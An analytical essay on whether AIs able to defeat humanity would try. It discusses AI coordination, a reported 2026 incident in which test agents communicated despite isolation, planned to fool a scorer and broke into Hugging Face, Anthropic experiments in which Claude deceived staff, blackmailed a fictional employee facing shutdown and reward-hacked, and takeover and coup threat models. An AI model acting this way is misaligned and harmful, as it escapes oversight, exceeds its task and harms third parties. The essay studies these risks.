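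The critique expects the United States and China to lead rival blocs that compete fiercely for chips and territory and see each other's AI as a threat to their existence. Governments might fund the first human-level AI and use it for military purposes. The rival blocs' AIs seem less likely to join forces than the ones in Karnofsky's essay, which belong to companies in an otherwise peaceful world. But rivalry could also make each AI more dangerous. The bloc that is behind would be in a hurry and might skip safety work, so its AI would be more likely to turn out hostile. Both blocs might also build fortified research sites with their own power supplies, which a hostile AI could use as a base.

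### Could AIs coordinate more cheaply than people?

Some writers expect AIs with different makers to cooperate easily, and the computer engineer Wei Dai has argued this for many years. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make managers and staff act in the owners' interests. Dai suggests merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because two of them could create a third to act for both.

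This third AI would pursue a combination of their goals. If U₁ and U₂ are scores for how much each AI values an outcome, the new AI could try to maximise

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where the weight w depends on how much bargaining power each side had. An AI that cares only about building telescopes and an AI that cares only about growing forests could agree on a successor that does some of both. Neither would need to worry about the other cheating later, because both would have handed their resources to the successor.

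The economist Robin Hanson hopes that humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines, as pensioners do in a foreign country, provided that the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect us. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replies that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protect us.

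Dai also concludes that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't, since the merged AI would have to either accept human control or refuse it. He presents this as a competitive disadvantage for safe AIs. But it also means those AIs would be hard to recruit into a coalition against people, which lowers the hostile share.

Hanson thinks it is implausible on its face that AIs will be vastly better at coordinating. He says that even agents with perfectly matching values can coordinate poorly, as when people in a lifeboat all want to reach land but row in different directions. Dai answers that most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values. He also expects developers to look for AIs that cooperate well, since this gives them a large competitive advantage.

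Merging also requires each AI to prove what it values. Today's models don't contain a formula for their goals that another AI could read. Even if they did, an AI could show its partner one program while running another. These problems may have solutions, but any solution would also give human overseers a very good tool for inspecting AIs.

Barnett accepts that AIs will coordinate better over time, but he expects this to happen gradually. If AIs slowly became able to act as larger and larger groups, people would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before one group was able to defeat everyone. He also notes that wealth, military power and business revenue are usually spread unevenly among many owners, and that a single one rarely holds more than 80%. So he considers one unified AI agent an unlikely opponent. (He doubts, too, that a takeover would serve an AI's interests,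 but that is a separate objection.)

His critics reply that people often see a danger growing and do little about it, as with climate change. They also think AIs don't need to merge into one agent to defeat humanity. European powers fought each other for centuries, yet ordinary coordination was enough for them to divide most of Africa with fairly little fighting among themselves. The treaties that African rulers had signed did not save them. AIs could likewise compete fiercely with one another and still leave people out of whatever deal they reached.

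Hanson has answered a similar comparison, between humans and horses. Humans coordinated far better than horses and came to control them, but horses didn't build humans, and no human started out serving a particular horse. Likewise, no African ruler had designed the Europeans to be useful. The coalition is unlikely to form if AIs really have the loyalties their makers intend, but a history of service won't prevent it if they don't. The disagreement about coordination is therefore largely about motives.

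### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 researchers got some direct evidence of how AI agents coordinate without being asked to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

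OpenAI invited outside investigators to study what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

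The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's own creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the weakness the agent has to use. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used to install software. On 8 July one of them left a request for help there as the name of a folder. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

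The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had done work that came from this coordinator. The agents invented mailboxes, named owners for shared projects, and allowed each other to veto risky steps. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn. When one hesitated to end its run early, others urged it to sacrifice itself, and it concluded that its chances were probably close to zero anyway.

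The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their work, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 more broadly in getting passwords or shared equipment. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group, although elsewhere agents commonly wrote about helping one another. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

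All this effort was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They believed the scorer would read the records of their work and catch them cheating, so they didn't hand the codes in. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have had full marks on the first night.

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack got going, more than 90% joined in. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

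### What the incident says about coordination

The incident makes it much harder to believe that AIs will fail to coordinate because they can't find each other or organise a large project. Hundreds of agents did both within three days, without orders from any person. They also didn't need a shared ultimate goal. Each had its own task, and they worked together because the same scorer was an obstacle for all of them. This closely resembles the coalition Karnofsky's readers described, in which agents team up because each expects to benefit.

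It is much weaker evidence that AIs would unite against humanity. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model taking the same test. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour. A conspiracy of all AIs would have to include models from rival companies, with different owners and tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which shows that two different models can join the same project, but the same company made both.

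The agents also don't appear to have been fighting people. When they wrote about falsifying the records of their work, it was always to fool the automatic scorer. They searched Hugging Face for clues, and one of the main coordinators of the earlier work seemed to lose interest when the search turned up no connection to the programs they had to break into. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't allow them to study whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the records, and warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

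The evidence on trust is mixed. For most of the week, the agents accepted messages from strangers based only on the sender's name. They started signing messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, and even then at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A person could easily have posed as an agent and asked what the plans were, as Karnofsky's reader suggested. But overseers can do this only if they know the channel exists. In early July, agents overloaded the system for installing software, and it broke down. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. Two days later, new agents had started leaving messages again.

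Coordination also went wrong in ordinary ways. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait, and made confident predictions that proved false. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The agents still coordinated well enough to break into a company, but AIs trying to defeat humanity would have to keep cooperating for far longer, against people trying to divide them.

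### Tests of ability depend on motives too

ExploitGym is supposed to measure ability, which it can do only if agents try to do the task. Many of these agents were trying to fool the scorer instead. If they had found a general way to fool it, their scores would have included break-ins to programs that nobody can break into by that route. Agents that wrecked their own runs to help the others would have counted as failures, however skilled they were.

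A low score can mean that a model can't do something or that it didn't try, as when AISI told models to underperform. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a model with the skill passes their test 90% of the time if it tries. If they are sure the model is trying, a failure lowers their estimate from 20% to about 2%. If they think a model with the skill has a 50% chance of failing deliberately, a failure lowers their estimate only to 12%.

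An inability argument therefore needs evidence that the system did its best, which is evidence about its motives. Passing a test is usually more informative than failing it, because a model can't easily pretend to have a skill it lacks. But the agents in July put several days of work into pretending to have skills they lacked.

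## Does the ability to defeat humanity make defeat likely?

A critic can accept every step of an argument from ability and still expect humanity to be fine, because AIs that could defeat us might never try. If we again ignore defeat that comes without an attempt,

P(defeat) = P(ability) × P(attempt given ability)

This is the same probability as in the locksmith formula, split up in a different order. An argument from ability is only about P(ability).

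### Two readers of one essay

Suppose Maria and Tom both read *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Maria starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AIs will ever be able to defeat humanity and a 20% chance that they would try if they could, so she puts the chance of defeat at 1%. After reading the essay, she thinks there is a 90% chance that AIs will be able to defeat humanity, which raises her estimate of the chance of defeat to 18%. Tom already thought there was a 90% chance that they would be able to, but he puts the chance that they would try at 0.1%, so his estimate starts at 0.09%. If the essay leaves him certain that AIs will be able to defeat humanity, his estimate rises to 0.1%.

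The same essay has made Maria eighteen times as worried and barely changed how worried Tom is. Both understood it, but they disagree about whether AIs would try to defeat humanity.

Maria may have raised her estimate too far, though. Perhaps she used to think that only a superintelligence could win, and her 20% was the chance that a superintelligence would try. Karnofsky has now persuaded her that ordinary human-level AIs could win as well. If she thinks those AIs would try only 2% of the time, the 85-point increase in her probability that AI could win adds 1.7 points to her probability of defeat, which should be 2.7% rather than 18%.

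Still, after the essay, she can no longer ignore arguments about what AIs want. When she put the chance that AIs could defeat humanity at 5%, the risk from an attempt couldn't exceed 5%, even if an attempt was certain. Now it could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how likely an attempt is.

Tom never had that protection. All his confidence rests on the 0.1%, and if he is wrong about it by a factor of a hundred, his chance of defeat is about 10%. It is hard to see how anyone could know such a small number to within a factor of a hundred. (Who has to justify it is a separate dispute.)

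### What would make an AI want to?

Pinker has made the best-known case for a number like Tom's. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract in Popular Science from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that the fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. In his view, humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because they evolved through natural selection, which is a competition, but engineers needn't build that desire into an AI. He says an AI could be like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their intelligence to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

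He had written much the same in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), adding that few people who predict a takeover consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve, and that the urge to dominate others comes from that instinct. They think takeover stories distract people from "more mundane but far more likely risks". LeCun later told the Financial Times, according to Futurism, that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even in humans. If the two were linked, he said, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

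Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it, but Bostrom makes the same point in his orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that we have no reason to expect hostile goals, while Bostrom concludes that we have no reason to expect friendly ones. Pinker's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power for its own sake, but Bostrom worries about an AI that would seek power only because it helps with other goals.

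The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and they didn't need a survival instinct to do it. Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. That may still be strictly true, since these agents broke into another company's computers.

An AI might also try to defeat humanity because someone told it to. In April 2023 somebody gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity, apparently to see what would happen, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. The agent had no ability to achieve the goal, but the incident suggests that if capable AIs obeyed anyone, one of them would soon make an attempt. Most companies train their models to refuse such requests, so the chance of an attempt depends partly on how reliably the models refuse and on whether criminals can remove that training.

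Pinker also thinks it is absurd to imagine an AI clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what we meant. He argues that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam wouldn't flood a town, because working out what a speaker intends is part of being intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with his main point, that being intelligent is different from wanting something. If that is right, an AI could understand that we didn't want the town flooded and not care.

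LeCun's more recent argument relies on engineering rather than evolution. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he proposed AI systems with fixed objectives and built-in guardrails, and compared the risk to flying. He thinks major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers build the systems properly. He may well be right, but planes became safe through a century of crashes, each followed by an investigation. The systems companies sell today also lack the design he recommends.

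### AIs that companies choose to build

Some people argue that very few possible minds would want humans around, so an AI will probably be hostile. The blogger titotal replies in *The bullseye framework* that AIs are "not being plucked randomly from possibility space". Developers aim for a small part of that space and discard AIs that fall outside it, such as one that screams profanities at everyone.

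titotal adds that the ability to conquer the world is a small target too. Most possible minds couldn't do it, including all 8 billion human ones. So developers are in a kind of race, in which AI has to become safe before it becomes able to defeat us. There are four places where an AI could end up:

| | Has no wish to defeat humanity | Wants to defeat humanity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Couldn't do it** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
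| **Could do it** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

titotal expects AIs to stay in the top row for a very long time. An AI there that attacks will lose, and people will then watch more closely and spend more on safety, which makes the next attempt both less likely and less likely to succeed. titotal also expects some AIs to attack too early, for fear that a stronger rival will overtake them.

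The point about random minds rebuts the crudest argument that AI would be hostile, but developers can discard only the failures they notice. Profanities are easy to notice, whereas an AI that behaves well only until it has a real chance of winning looks the same in testing as one that would continue to behave well. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some tests that it was being tested, and that when Anthropic's researchers altered another model internally so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. If training rewards good behaviour under observation, it may produce AI that behaves well only when it believes it is being observed.

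titotal also points out that there are already billions of general intelligences that don't want to kill or enslave everybody. If someone made titotal a god, titotal wouldn't tear up the Earth to serve a single goal. That is probably true of most people, but nobody has tested it. The people who came closest to having such power, like emperors and dictators, are not an encouraging sample, though they were hardly a random one.

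We also can't treat the table's rows and columns as independent. titotal mentions that weak AIs may not want to take over partly because they realise they would fail. If so, AIs that become strong enough to win (moving from the top row to the bottom) may also become more likely to want to take over (moving to the right), and Tom can't base his 0.1% on observations of systems that would lose.

### Would a takeover pay?

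Barnett doubts that humanity will face one unified AI agent, and he also doubts that such an agent would gain much by fighting. It could try to take everything by force, or it could get rich through trade and law, as most ambitious people do. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and the attacker might lose. He infers from the economics of war that two rational parties can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

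A small calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose an AI values owning everything at 1 and losing a war at 0. Let g be the share it could get peacefully, c the cost of a war, and p its chance of winning. It does better by fighting if

p − c > g.

If an AI could get 60% of what it wants through trade, and a war would use up 10% whoever won, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 70%. If people offered it just 5%, that threshold would fall to 15%.

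Arguments from ability concern an AI's chance of winning, and in this model that chance affects its motive to fight. An AI with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% share should stay peaceful, but if its chance rises to 95% and everything else stays the same, it should fight. We therefore can't raise P(ability) and assume that P(attempt given ability) is unchanged.

Barnett answers that if humans were easy to defeat, an AI would have little reason to do so, since we wouldn't threaten its power. His critics reply that we would remain a threat as long as we could build another AI with different goals. They add that an AI planning to build across the solar system might consider its losses from a war on Earth negligible, and that it might have to act quickly because its advantage wouldn't last.

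An AI might also be unable to trust us. If it grew rich peacefully, it would depend on governments not to take its property, and governments have often taken the property of rich outsiders who had no army. Barnett thinks the sensible response is to give AIs legal rights before they have a grievance, which would raise g. He still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within about 50 years at maybe 10%, a hundred times Tom's figure.

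All of this assumes that AIs weigh costs and benefits competently. The agents in July did not do this very well when they attacked a company for clues to a test they could already have passed.

### Armies and nuclear powers

We already live with people who could overpower us. Most armies could overthrow their governments if their officers agreed to, and nine states have nuclear weapons that could ruin any country without them. They seldom use this power. If the ability to defeat somebody made defeat likely, the argument goes, military rule would be far more common than it is.

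Many generals have seized power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. With around 150 countries in the world over that period, that is roughly one attempt per country every twenty years. At a steady 5% a year, a country's chance of at least one attempt within 50 years is 92%.

But the rate varies widely between countries. Bolivia had more than twenty coup attempts in those 61 years, while Sweden had none, though its army could presumably have arrested the cabinet at any time. So among groups with much the same ability, the rate of attempts ranges from about one every three years to too low to measure. This supports the objection, since it shows that we can't predict well from ability alone how often people will attempt something. But we don't know whether AIs would be more like Swedish officers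 or Bolivian ones.

The record of nuclear weapons seems more reassuring, but it is too short to show that the risk of their use is low. Only the United States has ever used them in war, against Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any. In the eighty years since, the nuclear states have held them for a combined total of about 500 years without using them again. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Counting each of those 500 years as a trial gives an upper limit of 0.6% a year for each state. At that rate, the chance that at least one of nine states would use them in the next 50 years is more than 90%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record includes some narrow escapes, such as the Cuban missile crisis.

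It helps to look at what holds these people back, and whether it would hold back an AI:

- Plotters who fail may go to prison or be shot. An AI that fails may be switched off or retrained. But a colonel who does nothing keeps his pension, whereas an AI that does nothing may be replaced by a newer model within the year.
- A colonel needs other officers to join him and soldiers to obey, and any of them could report him. AIs would need others too, unless the coordination assumption holds, and copies of one model may be easier to recruit than officers.
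- Generals and presidents live in the world they would wreck, and so do their children. AIs don't eat or breathe. At present they do need people to keep the electricity on, so they would also lose a great deal if society collapsed.
- Nuclear states fear retaliation, which works because each has cities it can't move. An AI with copies in many places is harder to threaten.
- Most officers in stable democracies believe that the army should obey elected politicians, and would be ashamed to do otherwise.

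The last of these probably explains most of the difference between Sweden and Bolivia, and training might give AIs something like it. If it did, Tom would be right. But countries acquired this restraint over generations, often after several coups, and a successful coup leaves people alive to try again. An army also can't defeat all of humanity, and there are no past cases of anyone who could, restrained or not.

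People who want to do terrible things tend to be bad at them, and Amodei thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated in humans. Somebody who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a steady character and a career to lose. Exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for almost twenty years while sending bombs, are rare. We have been relying on this correlation without noticing it. An AI doesn't need to get through graduate school or have a steady character to acquire its skills. Amodei's own worry is that AI will give a virologist's skills to people who could never have become virologists.

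### Four ways to survive

If ability alone doesn't make defeat likely, anyone who thinks it is likely must add a premise about motive. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne center their discussion on an argument that does this. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful", the philosophers mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and their time frame is the next few thousand years.

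"AI Survival Stories" examines the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper doesn't claim to prove either premise. It describes four main "survival stories", in each of which one premise is false. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because people ban the research (a cultural plateau). In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity. In the alignment story, AIs have no goal that leads them to do so. In the oversight story, some AIs do have such a goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

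Pinker and LeCun tell alignment stories, at least when they talk about motives. The oversight story in effect denies that AIs have the ability to defeat humanity in the sense used here. If people can disable any AI that attacks, an attack would fail, however clever the AIs are. So alignment is the only one of the four stories that accepts everything in an argument from ability.

The alignment story requires less of AIs than the word "alignment" suggests. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AIs need only be indifferent to us, perhaps because they care about nothing but obscure mathematics. The story even covers AIs that take over the Earth and leave us in something like a wildlife refuge. Cappelen and colleagues would count that as survival, but Karnofsky would call it defeat.

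They still think alignment faces serious problems. Companies will want AI workers that promote the company's success, often at other people's expense. AIs will compete with humans for energy and other scarce resources, and may resist our attempts to control them, whatever their other goals. Companies also wouldn't settle for AIs that were indifferent to human affairs. If a company built a brilliant AI that flew off into space to think about prime numbers, the company would build another that stayed and made money.

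The argument about companies is the weakest of these. Plenty of people work hard for firms that want to crush their competitors, but don't try to defeat humanity themselves. The point about the AI that flies away is stronger because it applies to every later system. In a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a commenter similarly says that even if the first sufficiently capable AI is safe, every later one must also be safe or be stopped by the AIs that already exist.

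A 0.1% chance that AIs will try to defeat humanity is hard to interpret without a time period. A total chance of 0.1% gives little cause for worry, but at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one attempt over three thousand years is 95%, provided the rate never changes. The rate might fall as people learn to build AIs that stay loyal. Cappelen and colleagues expect it to go up and down, with new dangers sometimes arriving before anyone has a defence.

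### Putting numbers on the stories

They then calculate the chance of destruction for several imaginary people, who each estimate how likely every survival story is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance gets a 0.5^4, or 6.25%, chance of destruction. To compare this with Maria and Tom, we can multiply the chances that the two plateaus fail, and then separately multiply the chances that alignment and oversight fail.

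| Outlook | Chance that AI becomes extremely powerful | Chance that it then destroys humanity | Overall chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist (90% for every story) | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist (50% for every story) | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Has most hope for alignment | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Has most hope for a ban | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist (10% for every story) | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

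If somebody proved that AI will become extremely powerful, each person's estimate would change to the figure in the third column. The strong optimist's would rise a hundredfold but still be only 1%. The pessimist's would rise from 66% to 81%. The person with the most hope for a ban would go from 48% to 72%, and would presumably be the most upset, because they had been counting on that ban.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. Even if you give the plateaus an 80% chance of saving us, you need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if the plateaus failed to keep the overall risk under 5%. That confidence doesn't seem outrageous, though, and the objection we started with is largely a reason for it.

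The results also depend on how many survival stories they list. At 50% each, three stories would leave a 12.5% chance of destruction and six would leave 1.6%. They mention that one could add a category for other survival stories, but don't add one themselves. Barnett's story, in which AIs could win but do better by trading, might count as a kind of alignment or need its own category. The same method could make the danger look tiny if a writer split the path to destruction into ten steps and gave each a 50% chance. So these numbers are useful for finding where two people disagree, but they are poor evidence of how worried anyone should be.

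### What Amodei says once he has granted ability

Amodei thinks the key question about his "country of geniuses" is whether it would choose to take over the world. He rejects two simple answers.

One argument that defeat is unlikely is that AIs do what we train them to do, and so are no more likely to turn on us than a robot vacuum cleaner is. He thinks the evidence is now clearly against this. In Anthropic's own experiments, Claude deceived employees after being given training data suggesting that the company was evil, and it sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee who was going to shut it down. When researchers told it not to cheat in training but left it ways to cheat, it cheated, concluded that it must be a bad person, and began behaving badly in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it helped them find flaws in the training. It is a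 little encouraging that a change of wording was enough, but worrying that the model's behavior depended on the wording.

The other answer is that training on many tasks will inevitably teach AIs to seek power, because power helps with nearly everything. Amodei thinks this is a vague argument about incentives, not a proof. It assumes that AIs pursue a single narrow goal in a coldly logical way, but real models learn a wide range of human-like characters from their training text, and later training mostly selects among these.

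He thinks misalignment is a real risk, though not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and that the risk doesn't depend on any particular story about how it would happen. An AI might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, conclude from our treatment of animals that humanity deserves to die, or become convinced that it is playing a video game. Each of these sounds silly by itself, but a model that is intelligent, persistent and hard to control may develop some strange motive, much as a small fraction of people turn out violent despite a decent upbringing.

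He calls the probability measurable but doesn't give a figure, though he thinks our odds are good if we act decisively and carefully. This puts him somewhere in the wide range between Tom and the people who expect disaster. The essay describes the two factors needed to work out his estimate of the chance of defeat only as "a fairly good shot" and "a real risk".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response on his blog, finds Amodei's claim about ability so obvious that it barely needs defending, but he objects to the part about motives. He thinks Amodei says only that things could go wrong, when he should say that they will unless people act wisely to prevent it. The case for power-seeking also doesn't depend on an AI having a single narrow goal, since power is useful to an AI that wants a hundred different things and to one that isn't yet sure what it wants.

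Mowshowitz expects the human-like characters that Amodei describes to fade as AIs improve. He sees them as ways of coping with limitations, and thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and simply act effectively. Amodei is more optimistic that training can shape an AI's character and that this character will carry over to new situations, and Anthropic trains Claude on that assumption. Nobody can settle this with today's models, because they still have those limitations. Tom's low number might still hold if Amodei is right, since more able AIs could be as trustworthy as earlier ones. If Mowshowitz is right, the chance of an attempt will rise along with the chance that it succeeds.

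## Does ability alone justify precaution?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky writes that anyone who believes AI could defeat humanity "should already be worried", even before considering how an AI might form goals of its own. Few things today could end civilisation if they "tried". If we are going to build one, he thinks that instead of asking why it would be dangerous, we should ask "Why wouldn't it be?" A footnote limits the claim to readers who also accept his other views, such as that this century could bring AI able to do most of what people do to advance science.

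Someone who argues that an AI's ability to defeat humanity is enough to justify precaution might mean that this ability makes defeat likely, that people who build such an AI owe everyone else evidence that it is safe, or that so much is at stake that even a small chance of defeat calls for action.

The ability of AIs to defeat us doesn't show that they are likely to, because someone who accepts that they could may still think they would almost never try. Karnofsky himself returns to motives near the end of his essay, where he says AI is worth his attention if there is "a real possibility" that AIs will have different values from ours and cooperate to defeat us. Still, people can sensibly worry about unlikely dangers. A patient whose lump has a 2% chance of being cancer should have it tested. For AI, the more useful questions are who should do the testing and how much it is worth spending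 on it.

### Who has to produce the evidence?

Governments already apply a rule like Karnofsky's to new medicines. Before selling a drug, a company has to run trials showing that the drug is safe enough, and regulators don't have to prove that it is poisonous. The rule exists because the company is in the best position to run the trials, and because approving a poison is usually worse than delaying a cure. It doesn't imply that untested drugs are usually dangerous. Both reasons also apply to AI, and the second applies more strongly than it does to drugs, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug but not an AI that has already defeated everyone.

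This rule requires Tom, the imaginary reader who thinks AIs that could defeat us would try only 0.1% of the time, to give evidence for his figure. Pinker would presumably answer that people who predict a catastrophe should produce the evidence. But neither rule determines who is right, because Tom's failure to support 0.1% wouldn't make 20% any more accurate.

Karnofsky also doesn't say how good an answer to his question would have to be. Requiring developers to prove that no AI would ever attack would amount to a ban, because none of them could prove it, but requiring them only to say that they had thought about it would achieve nothing.

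Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They showed that this couldn't happen by calculating that the heat would escape too fast for the fire to spread. A developer who accepts that its AI could defeat humanity can't make the same kind of argument. It has to show instead that the AI wouldn't try, which nobody knows how to calculate.

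### Does the rule apply to everything?

Critics can object that many groups could ruin us if they tried. The world's farmers could starve everyone else within a year or so by keeping their crops, yet we don't ask them to prove their good intentions.

Philosophers who study power face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Keith Dowding's "coalition problem", which is that for any person at any time, some group of other people could stop her from doing what she wants if they joined forces. One response is to ask how close the group is to acting together. The students in a typical classroom could drive their professor out, but none has reason to expect the others to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet is in a worse position, because the diners and staff can count on each other's help to remove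 him. Frank Lovett calls a group like the diners and staff a "latent team", meaning that its members have already solved the problems of acting together or are about to.

Like the students, farmers cannot easily act together, because they live all over the world and have no way to organise a global strike. AIs might be more like the diners, judging by how quickly the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves. So part of the reason to ask developers, but not farmers, for evidence is that AIs may find it much easier to act together. This reason relies on the coordination assumption, which is partly an assumption about motives.

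We have good reason to think farmers won't starve us, because people have depended on them for thousands of years and it hasn't happened. Karnofsky similarly reasons that natural disasters that could end civilisation must be rare, because civilisation has lasted for thousands of years. He also thinks an alien invasion is unlikely, because we have no evidence of one in millions of years. We have no such record of living with AI that could defeat us.

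Every new technology starts without a safety record. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that moved genes between species, because they feared creating new diseases. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. The diseases never appeared, and the US government relaxed its own rules within a few years. A critic could cite this as a precaution against a danger that didn't exist, but nobody could be sure of that at the time, and most of the work soon resumed. Whether ignorance justifies a precaution depends a great deal on how much the precaution would sacrifice.

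### What is a precaution worth?

Suppose a precaution costs c and has a probability p of averting a loss of L. On average it saves pL, so it is worth taking if

pL > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ L.

US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they write safety rules. If we use only $1 million for each of the world's 8 billion people, L is $8 quadrillion. A programme of testing and security that costs $80 billion is then worth having if its chance of preventing everyone's death is above 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Halting the most advanced AI work might cost $8 trillion, roughly 7% of a year's world output, and would be worth it if that chance were above 0.1%.

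p depends on AIs' motives, even though these thresholds look low enough to make motives irrelevant. It is the chance that AIs become able to defeat humanity, times the chance that they would then try, times the chance that the precaution would stop them. Suppose Tom and Maria both put the chance of ability at 90%, and Maria thinks there is a 20% chance that AIs with that ability would attack.

| Reader | Chance that able AIs would try | Chance that the precaution stops them | Chance that it averts the loss (p) | Worth $80 billion? | Worth $8 trillion? |
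| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | 20% | 10% | 1.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | 0.1% | 10% | 0.009% | Yes | No |
| Tom | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00009% | No | No |

So Tom should support the cheaper programme even though he thinks an attack is very unlikely, as long as the programme has a reasonable chance of working. He and Maria disagree only about the halt. If a precaution works 10% of the time, the halt is justified if AIs capable of defeating humanity would attack more than about one time in 90, and the cheaper programme is justified if they would do so more than about one time in 9,000. When the stakes are high, we don't need to know the exact chance of an attack, but we still need to know whether it is above the threshold for the precaution we are considering.

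A risk researcher commenting on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the same point about AI risk in general, arguing that estimates of the chance of doom matter only for particular decisions. People in policy discussions, the researcher says, care about these estimates mainly because a higher one makes them willing to give up more to reduce the risk.

A precaution might also raise the chance of defeat, for example if one country halts its research and a less careful rival takes the lead. We should compare the chance of defeat with and without the precaution. If the precaution raises it, a larger loss from defeat strengthens the case against the precaution. Precautions can also do harm that is easy to miss. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year delay to AI postponed treatments that would have saved 1% of them, 600,000 more people would die, a loss of another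 $600 billion at the same dollar value per life.

### People who would give the order

Tom's 0.1% covers only what AIs would do on their own. But an AI able to defeat humanity would also be dangerous if people directed it, and some people have always wanted to rule others.

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are most likely to attempt this, and that a coup could happen even in established democracies.

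*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently depend on other people. They need soldiers and officials, who can change sides, as Ceaușescu's army did. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were AIs built to obey only him would have much less reason to fear defection.

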